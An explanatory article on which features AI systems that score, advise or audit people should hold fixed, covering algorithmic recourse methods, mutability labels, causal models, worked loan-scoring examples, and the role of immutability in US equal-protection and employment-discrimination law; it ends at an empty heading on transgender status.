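# Which features an AI system should treat as immutable when reasoning about people

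## What it means to treat a fact about a person as fixed

AI systems that score, advise or describe people work from features, the recorded facts about a person, such as age or income, that a model takes as input. A model here is a rule that turns features into a number, and a decision usually follows from it. Lending is the standard example. The European Banking Authority (2025) lists credit scoring of individuals among the uses of AI, and *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) studies a platform on which software alone approves and prices personal loans. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, reports that language models, the systems behind chatbots, increasingly write the explanations people get when a system denies their request.

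An AI system that reasons about people has to treat some features as fixed. Software that tells a refused applicant how to qualify next time can't recommend a different birthplace, but an auditor looking for age bias has to vary age. Fixed features are usually called "immutable", which in the technical language of machine learning means that no recommended change may alter them. In *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026), the recommended profile must match the person's present profile on every immutable feature, while certain other features may change only in a prescribed direction. Lawyers and philosophers use the word differently, and engineers do not always keep to the technical meaning either.

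### An invented applicant

Suppose a lender scores people with this rule and lends to anyone who reaches 1.0:

score = 0.04 × income in thousands + 0.03 × age − 0.5 × missed payments in the last two years − 0.02 × debt ratio in percent

An applicant is 27, earns 32,000, has missed two payments in the last two years and has a debt ratio of 30%.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
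| Income | 32,000 | +1.28 |
| Age | 27 | +0.81 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −1.00 |
| Debt ratio | 30% | −0.60 |
| Total | | 0.49 |

The lender refuses the loan because the applicant's score is 0.51 points short. Several counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened had some fact been different) are true here. With everything else the same, either an income of 44,750 or a debt ratio of 4.5% would have been enough to get the loan. With one missed payment instead of two, the score would have been 0.99, and the lender would still have refused. If the applicant had been 44, the score would have been exactly 1.00, which is enough.

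The formula handles all of these the same way, without marking age as a different kind of feature from income. The designer has to add that distinction with a mutability label, which records their decision on whether and how a feature can change, and who can change it.

### Five claims behind one label

A designer who labels age "immutable" could mean any of the following.

1. The fact cannot change.
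2. The person cannot change it.
3. Nobody should ask the person to change it.
4. Nobody should vary it in a hypothetical.
5. The decision must not depend on it.

These senses of "fixed" are easy to confuse because several hold at once for some features. For example, no later event changes where somebody was born, so the person can't change it either, and advising them to do so would be absurd.

Unlike birthplace, age changes every year, but the applicant can't do anything about it. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) call a feature actionable if the person can change it by their own action, as with a bank balance. They class a credit score as mutable but not actionable, because it can change, for instance when the person pays debts regularly, but nobody can directly set their own. Their example of an immutable feature is birthplace. Age seems to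 belong with the credit score under this scheme, yet *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) gives age as its example of a feature that is "inherently fixed".

*ElliCE* (2026), which presents a method for generating advice, counts historical records as immutable along with demographic characteristics. This is right for any single missed payment, because the applicant can't undo it. But the lender's feature is the number of missed payments in the last two years. That number falls by itself as old missed payments pass the two-year mark, so the feature isn't immutable.

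It can be improper to ask a person to change something even when they are able to change it. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) treats age and number of dependents as immutable in its experiments on records of real loan applicants. The number of dependents can change, and people often change it on purpose. The best reason for treating it as immutable is that a lender should not give advice on the size of a family. Software that reads the label cannot distinguish this reason from the reason for treating age as immutable.

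The last two claims on the list restrict what the system or its examiners may do, whatever the person can or can't change. They also pull against each other. If a decision must not depend on age, someone has to be able to find out whether it does, and the direct way to find out is to vary age and watch the result. (Whether such a hypothetical even makes sense for race or sex is in dispute. For age the trouble is milder.)

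When an AI system refuses to judge people by a trait, it can be harder to check how the system treats that trait. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) describes a test in which language models had to choose between younger and older job candidates. Two of the ten models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, declined to choose on the basis of age. Claude's refusal rate was 83% on age, compared with 8% when the candidates differed in social class. Refusing is a respectable hiring policy, but it left the auditors with no usable score for either model on that test, so both were dropped from the ranking for age bias. The missing scores don't show that the models are unbiased, since a model that won't answer a blunt question about age may still respond to age when it reads a whole CV.

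### The same feature under four tasks

The system's task determines which of the five claims matters. In the invented case, for example, the right way to treat age depends on whether the system is giving advice, testing for discrimination, forecasting or making a decision.

Advice concerns recourse, a person's ability to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one by changing actionable features. Karimi and colleagues distinguish a refused applicant's question of why they were rejected from the question of what they can do to get the loan in future. "You are 27" is part of a true answer to the first question but doesn't help with the second. Advice must therefore hold age fixed, and a label recording that age only rises doesn't ensure this. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem, 2023) presents a software package that lets the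 user mark a feature as free to move both ways, only up, only down or not at all. In one demonstration on credit data, the only constraint was that age could not fall, and the software recommended a higher income and a higher age for most of the ten borrowers. The label was accurate, since people do get older, but it still allowed useless advice about age, such as telling the applicant here to wait 17 years.

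With age held at 27, the applicant can still be given useful advice, since an income of 38,000 and a debt ratio of 16% would bring the score to 1.01. But each further feature treated as fixed narrows the options. Suppose the applicant looks after a parent and can't take on more hours, and the debt ratio can't realistically go below 15%. If the two missed payments also stay as they are, the best reachable score is 0.79. The refusal is then a fixed prediction, meaning that no permitted change to the applicant's features would reverse it. Budde and colleagues measured how fast this happens on partly artificial data modelled on German credit records. When people could act on all four of the changeable features, a search with full knowledge of how the features affect one another found workable advice for 96% of them, meaning advice that reversed the decision and led to a realistic profile. The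 figure was 80% with three features, 54% with two, and 22% with one. The data are stylised and the experimenters picked the frozen features at random, so the percentages won't carry over to a real bank, but the downward trend will, because removing options can never make a solution easier to find.

Testing for age discrimination requires changing age, the feature the adviser had to leave alone. *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) describes the common method as comparing what happened with what would have happened had the protected characteristic been different. (A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids or restricts unequal treatment.) If the tester sets age to 44 and keeps the income, missed payments and debt ratio the same, the refusal becomes an approval, so age made the difference. This doesn't settle whether the refusal was unlawful, but the question would not have come up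 if the tester had held age fixed.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish these two tasks by time. Advice aims at a future decision, whereas someone who contests a decision wants a past one revoked. A rejected job candidate who wants to do better next time can't use the information that being three years younger would have secured an interview, but the same information may support a complaint. They observe that the features worth varying to expose discrimination, such as race, gender and age, tend not to be useful for advice because they are hard or impossible to change at will. They also argue that a person should be free to rely on any such counterfactual, even if a smaller change elsewhere would also have reversed the decision. On that view, the lender can't answer a complaint about age by truthfully pointing out that 12,750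 more in income would also have changed the outcome.

The phrase "otherwise identical" is complicated because changing one feature can change others. In the loan example of *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), gender affects both salary and bank balance, so imagining a female applicant as male changes those figures too. Age could work the same way. If each extra year of age brought 400 more in income, the invented applicant would qualify at 39, five years sooner than in the comparison that holds income fixed. To work out what else changes with age, the tester needs a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations specifying which depend on which. Holding everything else fixed is also a choice, and it can conceal or exaggerate a good deal, depending on what the tester wants to know.

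A forecast has to let age advance with time. Suppose the applicant missed one payment eighteen months ago and another three months ago, and the lender wants to know whether the applicant will qualify in a year with the same income and debt ratio and no new missed payments. By then, the older missed payment will be outside the two-year window. The applicant will be 28, which gives a score of 1.02 and an approval. If the forecast keeps age at 27, the score is 0.99 and the forecast wrongly predicts another refusal. A designer who copied the advice tool's settings into the forecasting tool would make this mistake.

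In an illustration from *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024), age is a feature that a person cannot act on but that still increases with each time step. The paper's main result is that a recommendation that would have worked when the applicant received it may no longer work by the time they complete it. Getting a degree or paying down a debt takes months or years, and wages, interest rates and much else may change in that time. Treating a feature as fixed is harmless only over a period in which it does not change.

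Suppose the lender must not use age. Deleting the age term would lower every applicant's score, so say the lender instead gives everyone the 1.20 points that a 40-year-old used to get. The 27-year-old applicant and the otherwise identical 44-year-old now both score 0.88, and the lender refuses them both, although it would have approved the 44-year-old under the old rule. The test's finding that age made a difference between the two therefore doesn't show that an age-blind rule would have given the 27-year-old the loan.

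Deleting a feature also does not guarantee that its influence goes away. If the lender replaced age with the number of years since the applicant first opened a bank account, much of the old pattern would return, because the new feature would be a proxy, a feature that carries information about another one. An auditor needs to know people's ages to detect this, but a lender that took the ban most seriously might never have recorded them. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* reports this difficulty in practice. The law forbids lenders to collect applicants' protected characteristics, so the researchers had to infer demographics from names before they could begin an audit.

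### Who writes the label

Each of these treatments of age is acceptable for its own task. Mistakes arise when people move a label from one task to another, or write it without specifying which claim it makes. At present, whoever configures the software usually writes the label. If nobody does, the software may run anyway. The package by Altmeyer and colleagues assumes by default that every feature, including age, can either increase or decrease.

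Budde and colleagues propose asking applicants, before the system computes any advice, which features they can act on and how hard each would be to change, because one person may not be able to make a change that another can. An applicant who cares for a parent knows something about their ability to raise their income that no designer could have specified in advance. But this works only for questions about ability. Applicants have no special authority to decide whether a lender may consider age or whether a bank should comment on anyone's family, and it isn't obvious that the designer does either.

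Each label raises the question of who gets to decide it, and whether the decision rests on a fact about the world, a fact about this person, a view about what it is decent to ask, or a rule of law. Other people may also find the decision hard to check. A refused applicant who hears only "raise your income to 44,750" can't tell whether the lender left age out because nobody can act on it or because the lender preferred not to mention it. Huang and Grote take the second possibility seriously, since an institution can choose, from many true counterfactuals, the ones that suit it.

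## How machine learning separates immutable, mutable and actionable features

In machine learning, labelling a feature immutable gives an instruction to a search. The search goes back to 2017, when Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explaining an automated refusal by describing how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to go the other way. Countless sets of facts would do, so their method looks for the set nearest to the person's own. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, put the problem in a standard form. (They are three of the four authors of the recourse survey.) Let x₀ be the person's present profile, meaning the full list of their feature values, and let h(x) be the decision that a profile x receives. Then:

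choose x to minimise distance(x, x₀), subject to h(x) ≠ h(x₀)

An optional condition keeps x plausible, meaning that it resembles people in the data. The problem treats age and income alike. If the nearest approved profile belongs to someone ten years younger, that profile is the answer, and it may be a good explanation. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that a counterfactual in which a bank's customer would have to "grow younger" reveals an age bias, even though the customer can't act on it.

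In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu replaced the search for a profile with a search for a change:

choose δ to minimise cost(δ), subject to h(x₀ + δ) ≠ h(x₀) and δ in F

Here δ lists the change in each feature, cost(δ) measures how hard those changes are, and F is the set of permitted changes. F is meant to exclude advice such as changing gender or getting younger. In the technical sense, a feature is immutable if no change in F alters it.

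### The applicant's cheapest plan

The applicant from the invented lender scores 0.49 and needs 1.0. Suppose income can rise by at most 8,000, the debt ratio can fall by at most 10 percentage points, and F keeps age and missed payments at their current values.

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.49 |
| Income up by 8,000 | 0.81 |
| Debt ratio down by 10 points | 0.69 |
| Both | 1.01 |
| Two years' wait, with nothing else changed and no new missed payments | 1.55 |

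Neither step is enough alone, and both together clear the threshold by 0.01. The applicant could stop 250 short on income or half a point short on the debt ratio, but not both. The search chooses between these options using a cost function. If raising income by 1,000 is as hard as taking one point off the debt ratio, the easiest plan is to raise income by the full 8,000 and cut the ratio by 9.5 points. If it is three times as hard, the easiest plan is to raise income by 7,750 and cut the ratio by the full 10 points. The designer can't tell from the lender's records which assumption is right, and so has to judge how hard each change is as well as which features can change.

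Mislabeling a feature does more harm than assigning it the wrong cost. If F allowed changes to the count of missed payments, the search could recommend one fewer missed payment and 250 more in income, which scores exactly 1.00. The applicant couldn't follow this recommendation, despite its apparent low cost, because they can't go back and make the payment on time.

Waiting two years works better than anything the applicant could do. It adds a full point because the missed payments leave the two-year window, and another 0.06 because the applicant will be 29. With the dates assumed earlier, one year would be enough. The search can't find this option because F contains only things the person does, and no time passes in the model while they do them. A lender that relied on the search would tell the applicant to find 8,000 a year when waiting would have worked. The applicant may need the money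 now, in which case waiting is no use, but they can only decide that if someone tells them about the option.

### Features that change without anyone setting them

A search over F sorts features into those it may alter and those it may not. Karimi and colleagues argue that this is adequate only if no feature affects any other. In that case, a feature can change only if somebody changes it directly, so a feature that nobody can act on cannot change. When features do affect one another, a feature that nobody can change directly may still change because another feature does. A credit score is an example, so it needs a third class, mutable but not actionable, alongside immutable features such as race and actionable ones such as a bank balance.

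The software may set an actionable feature, such as a bank balance, to a new value. It may not directly set a feature that is mutable but not actionable, such as a credit score, but it must recompute the score whenever salary or savings change. It may not change an immutable feature, such as race, or take any action that would change it indirectly.

They also distinguish between feasible and plausible. A bank may well have a customer who is just like the applicant but has a higher credit score, so that profile is plausible. But no one can set their own credit score, so the change is not feasible.

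The applicant's missed payments are mutable but not actionable, though they fit this category awkwardly. In this scheme, such a feature changes when its causes in the model change, but the number of missed payments changes with the date. A designer who wants to account for waiting has to include time in the model. Karimi and colleagues do something close to this in a trial on German Credit, a widely used set of 1,000 loan records. They label age "actionable but can only increase", which makes waiting a year an available action. Age stands in for time there, since no one acts on their own age. This captures only the effects of waiting that the designer has attached to age, which probably don't include an old missed payment dropping out of the record.

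### Working out what an action would do

The larger objection in *Algorithmic Recourse* is that a target profile doesn't tell people what to do to reach it. In the paper's example, a person earns 75,000 and has 25,000 in the bank, and a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches 225,000. This person's total is 200,000. The nearest-profile method finds that they would qualify with a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise also increases the balance, so a salary of 85,000 is enough.

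To get this answer, the software needs a causal model, which it uses in three steps. First, it uses the observed facts to work out what is specific to this person. Here, 30% of 75,000 is 22,500, so the other 2,500 of the balance came from elsewhere. Second, it sets the salary to 85,000, overriding whatever normally determines salary. Such an imposed change is called an intervention. Third, it runs the remaining equations forward. The balance becomes 25,500 plus the same 2,500, or 28,000, and 85,000 plus five times 28,000 is 225,000. The causal version of the recourse problem keeps the cost and the permitted set F, but the search is over interventions, and each is judged by the profile it would lead to. By the paper's measure, the raise of 10,000 takes about half as much effort as adding 5,000 to the balance directly.

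Ignoring how features affect one another can also produce advice that fails. Karimi and colleagues describe a team choosing where to plant rice. Moving the paddy 100 metres uphill might look like an improvement if everything else is held constant, but the temperature drops by about a degree, so the predicted yield may not improve. They prove that changing just the features that differ between the current and target profiles is guaranteed to work only if those features affect no others.

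The same point applies to the invented applicant, whose debt ratio depends on income. If the ratio is yearly repayments divided by income, a ratio of 30% on an income of 32,000 means repayments of 9,600. When income rises and repayments stay the same, the ratio falls, so an income of about 41,400 would be enough for approval, instead of the 44,750 that the lender's formula seems to require. The joint plan also gets easier. Working from the present income, the applicant would take "ten points off the debt ratio" to mean cutting repayments by 3,200 a year. At an income of 40,000, the ratio is already 24%, and cutting repayments by 1,600 brings it to 20%.

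Actions also differ in how they change features. Someone who borrows from family to raise their bank balance will normally keep saving, so the loan adds to the balance given by the savings equation. Other actions replace the equation for a feature. If a farmer builds a climate-controlled greenhouse, for example, altitude no longer affects the temperature inside. One action may also change several features. A better-paid job raises income but resets the length of employment, which a lender may hold against the applicant.

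In the German Credit data, the model rated as a bad risk a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow 1,938 over 24 months. The search that ignored causes recommended that he wait six years. The causal search recommended that he wait one year and borrow 800 less, after which the model predicted that the repayment period would shorten to 22 months with no further action. Across 50 people rated bad risks, the recommendations that ignored causes required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones when the lender's model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

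These figures assume that the causal model is correct, and the experimenters had fitted its equations to the same kind of data by linear regression. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that observational data alone cannot establish which causal model is true. Hamer, Perello and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Steps to Success*, say that the necessary causal knowledge is often unavailable in practice, and their method does without it. That is a reasonable engineering choice, but it amounts to assuming that no feature affects any other, which is false for salary and bank balance.

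### Why the causes of an immutable feature must be immutable

Causal models bring a further rule about labels. Karimi and colleagues require that every direct or indirect cause of an immutable feature also be immutable. Suppose income is actionable and an immutable feature depends on it. Following advice to raise income would then change the immutable feature, which contradicts its label, so income can't be actionable. The rule doesn't apply to the causes of a credit score, because a feature that is mutable but not actionable can change when its causes do.

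Their example is that if race is immutable, birthplace must be too. This assumes that birthplace is a cause of race, which is odd, because being born in another town would not have given anyone different ancestors. It is more natural to think that the parents' origins account for both. The assumption does no harm here, since birthplace is fixed anyway.

The number of dependents is a harder test. Suppose the lender's designer labels it immutable to spare applicants' feelings, on the view that an adviser should not comment on family size. Suppose also that income affects the number of dependents in the causal model, since people who earn more are more willing to have a child or take in a relative. The rule then forbids any advice about income. The applicant can change only the debt ratio, which brings the score to 0.69 at best, so the refusal becomes a fixed prediction. An applicant who could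 have qualified by earning more therefore gets no advice at all.

If a person can act on income, and income affects the number of dependents, then the number of dependents can change and should not be labelled immutable. Labelling it mutable but not actionable achieves what the designer wanted, because the software can still recommend a higher income but never recommends changing the number of dependents. The rule is a useful check on labels based on facts about the world, since an actionable cause shows that either the label or the causal model is mistaken. But when a feature is labelled immutable because recommending a change to it would be improper, the rule also prohibits recommending changes to other features, even where those recommendations would be proper.

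### Changes that go only one way

Some features can change in only one direction. Age can only increase, for example, so the permitted set F includes the condition that new age ≥ present age. The package by Altmeyer and colleagues has settings for such features, including "up only" and "down only". They give the time left until a deadline as an example of a feature that can only decrease, and skin colour and ethnicity as examples of features that cannot change at all. Hamer and colleagues call one-way features "semi-mutable" and include education among them, reasoning that people do not become less educated.

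The settings protect a feature only if the search method applies them. In the 2023 version of the package, they did not yet work with methods that search a compressed representation of the data instead of the features themselves. A designer could have marked ethnicity as fixed, then lost that protection by switching to one of those methods.

A one-way label also leaves out how fast a feature changes and which other features must change with it. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) addresses part of this by linking age and education in Adult, a set of American census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The method penalises any suggested profile in which age falls, or in which education rises but age does not. The penalty applies if a person gains a degree without ageing, but not if they complete four years of study while ageing by one, because the rule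 doesn't specify how much age must rise.

Under the linked rule, more education requires a higher age, so a system that freezes age must also freeze education. Hamer and colleagues freeze age on the same census records but let education rise, so any advice to study produces a profile that Markou and colleagues would class as infeasible. Freezing age prevents the system from recommending that someone get older, while letting age rise keeps the recommended profile feasible. A designer can get both benefits by making age mutable but not actionable, so that it rises when the system recommends more study but is never itself a recommendation.

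Some restrictions can't be expressed by labeling a single feature. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a person on a temporary visa who cannot apply for credit, so whether that action is available depends on the value of another feature. They also note that the order of actions can matter, as when a patient can have heart surgery only after medication has brought their blood pressure under control.

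### The same records under different labels

Researchers who work on the same data often label its features differently, which suggests that the labels don't simply record facts. Besides German Credit and Adult, many use Give Me Some Credit, a set of borrowers' records for predicting financial distress within two years. *Everything is Relative* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Santorella and Brown, 2021), a study of bias, also applies the three classes to German Credit. The table shows some of the labels researchers chose.

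| Data and feature | Label | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit: age | Immutable in *ElliCE* | Actionable, up only, for Karimi and colleagues |
| German Credit: credit history | Immutable in *ElliCE* | Actionable for Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues |
| German Credit: length of loan | Free to change in *ElliCE* | Mutable but not actionable for Karimi and colleagues |
| German Credit: dependents, foreign-worker status | Immutable in *ElliCE* | |
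| Adult: age | Immutable for Hamer and colleagues | Up only for Markou and colleagues |
| Adult: marital status, native country | Immutable for Hamer and colleagues | |
| Give Me Some Credit: age | Immutable for Hamer and colleagues | Up only for Altmeyer and colleagues |
| Give Me Some Credit: dependents | Free to change for Hamer and colleagues | Free to change for Altmeyer and colleagues |

Some of these papers freeze age and others let it rise. Only *ElliCE* gives a case-specific reason for its choice. Its example is a man of 44 whose nearest workable profile has him aged 54, a ten-year wait that the paper calls infeasible for him. With age and nine other features frozen, the advice is to borrow 7,073 Deutschmarks instead of 10,127, repay over about 35 months instead of 48, and register a telephone. Infeasibility is a good reason not to recommend a ten-year wait, but it doesn't rule out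 a one-year wait, which Karimi and colleagues' method recommended to the man of 32.

The number of dependents is labeled immutable in one data set but changeable in another, Give Me Some Credit. Software that follows the Give Me Some Credit labels could therefore advise people to have fewer dependents. I doubt that any of the researchers would defend that advice. Most likely, nobody thought about the feature, because the experiments were about something else.

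Marital status raises a similar problem. People marry and divorce, so Hamer and colleagues' label can't mean that the feature never changes, and they give no separate reason for it. German Credit records marital status and sex as one feature, so both must get the same label. *ElliCE* treats this combined feature as immutable, along with foreign-worker status, which a person can lose by becoming a citizen, and the purpose of the loan. In the paper's example the loan is for a new car, and the applicant could change that purpose by choosing a used one. The paper does add that users may choose which features to fix, according to what is actionable for them at the time.

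The dispute over whether credit history is actionable has practical consequences. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues treat it as actionable, and their results suggest that having a "critical account" or credit at other banks raised a person's rating most, while having repaid earlier credit properly was among the features that lowered it most. That may accurately describe their model, but a person with a clean record who followed it as advice would have to spoil that record.

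They also use the classes to diagnose bias. They matched people a model rated as bad risks with people it rated as good risks, then measured the gap between them separately for each class of feature. For immutable features, the gap differed more by sex than by age, and they conclude that the model seems to disadvantage women for attributes women cannot change. This finding depends on which features count as immutable. Treating credit history as immutable, as *ElliCE* does, could change the result even if the model and the people stayed the same.

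Labels can also make a search method look better or worse than it is. In a test on Give Me Some Credit with age frozen, only 8% of the training examples that one model approved were people aged 59 or under. A method that looks for approved profiles among people with the same frozen features found advice for just 6% of those refused. Three other methods, under the same labels, succeeded for 98% or 99%. The low figure therefore came from the way the method searched, and it would be a mistake to tell the other 94% that they had no options. (Proving that no option exists takes a different kind of test.)

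Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, calls the labels "judgements about the world, not facts in the data". To measure how much they matter, Luzio took the recommendations of several methods on three data sets, undid every recommended change that the person could not make, and ran the model again. One method, which changes very few features, had produced the desired prediction for 99% of people. After the correction, it did so for 41%, and for under 12% on Taiwanese credit-card records. The success rate fell most for methods that change few features, because losing one of two or three recommended changes leaves little of the recommendation. Luzio's own method, which takes the labels into account while it searches, reached 57%, a result that Luzio says "nobody should deploy".

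The usual score for these methods measures only whether the model would approve the new profile, so it doesn't detect advice that the applicant can't follow. In one of Luzio's examples, the advice includes raising the average age of the applicant's credit accounts from 38 months to 74, which would mean having opened them three years earlier.

When Luzio was unsure about a feature, the paper counts it as mutable. Luzio found no defensible labels for a fourth data set, which has 64 accounting ratios from company records, and left it out of the comparison. Counting doubtful features as mutable suits a cautious estimate of how much advice fails, because stricter labels could only raise the failure rate. It is less obviously right for a lender, since wrongly marking a feature mutable can lead an applicant to attempt something they cannot do. The opposite error is also harmful because it can hide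 the one change that would have got them the loan.

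## Traits a person cannot change: the test in United States law

American courts consider whether people can change a trait when deciding how closely to examine a law that sorts people by it. This use of immutability is much older than software that advises refused borrowers, and it serves a different purpose.

Nearly every law sorts people somehow. States set minimum ages, license some professions and pay benefits to households below a certain income. The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment promises everyone "the equal protection of the laws", but courts can't read that as a ban on all sorting. They presume that most laws are valid and look harder at a few kinds. There are three levels of examination:

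- Under rational-basis review, a law stands if any conceivable facts would make it a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate goal.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that sorting people this way substantially serves an important goal.
- Under strict scrutiny, it must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

The level of scrutiny often decides the case. Lawyers call a ground "suspect" if it brings strict scrutiny, as race does, and "quasi-suspect" if it brings intermediate scrutiny. To choose the level, judges consider whether the group has a history of unequal treatment, whether it lacks political power, whether the trait is related to ability, and whether the trait is immutable.

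### The accident of birth

The best-known statement of why immutability matters comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973). Sharron Frontiero, an Air Force lieutenant, applied for a housing allowance and medical benefits for her husband. A serviceman received these for his wife automatically, but a servicewoman had to prove that her husband relied on her for more than half of his support. Frontiero's husband did not qualify because his veterans' benefits covered $205 of his monthly living expenses of about $354. Eight of the nine justices found the rule unconstitutional.

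Justice William Brennan, writing for four of them, argued that laws sorting people by sex deserve strict scrutiny. Part of the argument runs as follows:

1. Legal burdens should bear some relationship to individual responsibility.
2. Sex is an immutable characteristic, determined solely by the accident of birth.
3. Nobody is responsible for an accident of birth.
4. So a law that burdens people because of their sex seems to violate the principle in step 1.

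Brennan leaves step 3 unstated. The argument would also make physical disability and low intelligence suspect grounds, since nobody chooses to be born with either, but Brennan names both as grounds that are not suspect. To separate them from sex, he adds that sex frequently "bears no relation to ability to perform or contribute to society". Even here, immutability was one reason among several, as Brennan also relies on the long history of laws that kept women from voting, holding office or owning property.

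Step 2 combines two ideas, that the person did not choose the trait and that they can't change it now. Only the first matters to an argument about responsibility. The invented loan applicant can't undo an old missed payment but may well have been responsible for missing it. If so, Brennan's reasoning does not protect them. Foreign nationality is the reverse, because people don't choose the nationality they are born with but can sometimes change it.

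Brennan was one vote short of a majority. Three justices who agreed with the result thought it too early to decide whether sex was a suspect classification, because the states were then voting on the Equal Rights Amendment. The Court adopted intermediate scrutiny for sex in 1976, in *Craig v. Boren*, and has used it since.

### Traits that change and traits that do not

If immutability controlled the level of scrutiny, the second column of this table would predict the third.

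| Ground | Can it change? | Usual level of scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Race, national origin | Courts treat them as immutable | Strict |
| Sex | Courts treat it as immutable | Intermediate |
| Alienage (not being a citizen) | Yes, by naturalising | Strict, for many state laws |
| Birth outside marriage | Sometimes, if the parents act | Intermediate |
| Age | Every year, but not by choice | Rational basis |
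| Intellectual disability | The Court treated it as immutable | Rational basis |
| Poverty | Yes | Rational basis |

Alienage, the status of being a noncitizen, is the usual example of a trait that receives strict scrutiny even though it can change. In *Graham v. Richardson* (1971), the Court struck down state laws that withheld welfare from noncitizens, including an Arizona law that required many years of residence first. The justices disagreed about whether the ability to change mattered in *Nyquist v. Mauclet* (1977), which concerned a New York law that denied certain student aid to resident noncitizens unless they had applied for citizenship or said they intended to. Justice William Rehnquist argued in dissent that strict scrutiny was inappropriate because these people could leave the disfavoured group whenever they chose. The majority replied that most resident noncitizens become eligible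 for citizenship after about five years, and that the Court had never limited its protection to those who were not yet eligible.

In a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), Justice Samuel Alito argues that these alienage cases reveal little about immutability because the Court was mostly protecting the federal government's control of immigration. He points out that the strict rule applies only to state laws and only to lawfully admitted noncitizens. His reading explains these odd limits but not everything in *Graham*, where the Court also described noncitizens as a prime example of a "discrete and insular" minority, its phrase for a group that ordinary politics may fail to protect.

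Birth outside marriage is a better counterexample, because immigration powers can't explain it. In some circumstances a child's legal status changes when the parents marry or the father establishes paternity, yet laws that burden such children still receive intermediate scrutiny. In recourse terms, the status is mutable but not actionable, because the child cannot bring the change about. Brennan's principle about individual responsibility came from a 1972 case about these children. The principle requires that the person lacked control, which is a weaker condition than immutability.

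Immutability also does not guarantee close scrutiny. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), a state police officer who had recently passed a medical examination challenged a law that required officers to retire at 50. The Court applied rational-basis review and upheld the law. It reasoned that older people had not experienced the kind of purposeful unequal treatment that racial minorities had, and that everyone who lives long enough reaches old age. Alito's summary of the case in *Skrmetti* calls age "an immutable characteristic". Since age changes every year, he can only mean that nobody controls it. Software that allows a person's age to rise could therefore be consistent with the facts behind a judge's description of age as immutable.

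*Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985) concerned a Texas city that required a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities. The Court accepted that the residents' disabilities were immutable and that they faced real prejudice, but it declined to treat intellectual disability as a quasi-suspect classification. It thought that legislatures had legitimate reasons to make special provision for them, that legislatures had recently passed laws to help them, and that the group was too varied for judges to supervise every distinction. The city still lost, because the Court found that the permit requirement rested on irrational prejudice, which fails even the most lenient review.

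Alito concludes from such cases that no single characteristic is enough to entitle a group to heightened scrutiny. The phrase judges usually quote, "obvious, immutable, or distinguishing characteristics", supports this because it lists immutability as one option among three. Congress may still protect a group that fails the constitutional test, as it did with the Age Discrimination in Employment Act in 1967 and the Americans with Disabilities Act in 1990.

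### Hair texture and hairstyle

The Equal Protection Clause binds governments, while private employers are subject to statutes, chiefly Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Title VII doesn't contain the word "immutable", and it covers religion, which people can change. Some courts have nevertheless used immutability to decide what counts as discrimination because of race.

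In 2010 Chastity Jones, a Black woman, applied for a customer service job at Catastrophe Management Solutions, an insurance claims company in Alabama. The company offered her the job, then withdrew the offer when she refused to cut off her dreadlocks. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, sued. It argued that banning dreadlocks discriminates by race because they suit the natural texture of Black people's hair and are strongly associated with Black people culturally.

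In *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2016), the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia ruled for the employer. The judges reasoned that a company may refuse to hire someone because of a hairstyle, even one closely associated with one race, since the person can choose another, but not because of the texture of Black hair, which is immutable. They relied on a 1975 decision against a man whom a newspaper had refused to hire because of his long hair.

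The distinction is less firm than it looks. People can change the texture of their hair with heat or chemicals, so texture would be mutable if that only required that a trait could be changed. The court must have meant that a trait is immutable if a person has it without doing anything. But some hair forms locks when left alone, so by that test at least some dreadlocks would be protected.

The company had in effect offered Jones recourse by naming one feature she could change and promising that changing it would reverse the decision. Software for producing advice would count this as a success, since the change was easy and certain to work. In court, the claim failed because Jones could make that change. An employer gains a legal defence if it can describe its objection as one to a changeable feature, however closely that feature tracks race.

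Many state legislatures have rejected that result. California passed the first CROWN Act ("Creating a Respectful and Open World for Natural Hair") in 2019, and more than twenty states have followed. The California statute defines race to include traits historically associated with race, such as hair texture and "protective hairstyles" like braids, locks and twists. In its findings, the legislature complained that courts had accepted the afro as a natural presentation of Black hair but did not recognize that braids, twists and locks can be natural too. Under such a law, an applicant in Jones's position no longer has to prove that a hairstyle is immutable. The statutes make a person's ability to change their hair irrelevant, as some courts do by asking whether a person should have to change.

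### Is transgender status immutable?

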